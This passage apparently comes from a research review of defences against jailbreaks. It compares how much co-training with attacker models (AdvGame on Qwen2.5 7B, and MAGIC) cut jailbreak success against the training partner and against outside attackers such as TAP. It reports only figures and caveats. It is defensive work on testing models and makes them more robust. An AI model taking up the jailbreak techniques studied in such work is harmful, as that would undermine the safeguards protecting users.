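Two of the co-training experiments on jailbreaks report enough figures for a rough version of this test. Training Qwen2.5 7B with AdvGame cut the success of both its own attacker and TAP, an attacker not used in the training, by about 80%. In MAGIC, success fell by 84% for the defender's training partner and by 72% for an untrained attacker. Neither defender seems to have overfitted its partner much, but the evidence is limited because TAP was the only outside attacker in AdvGame's comparison and MAGIC's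 untrained attacker was the same base model as the partner.
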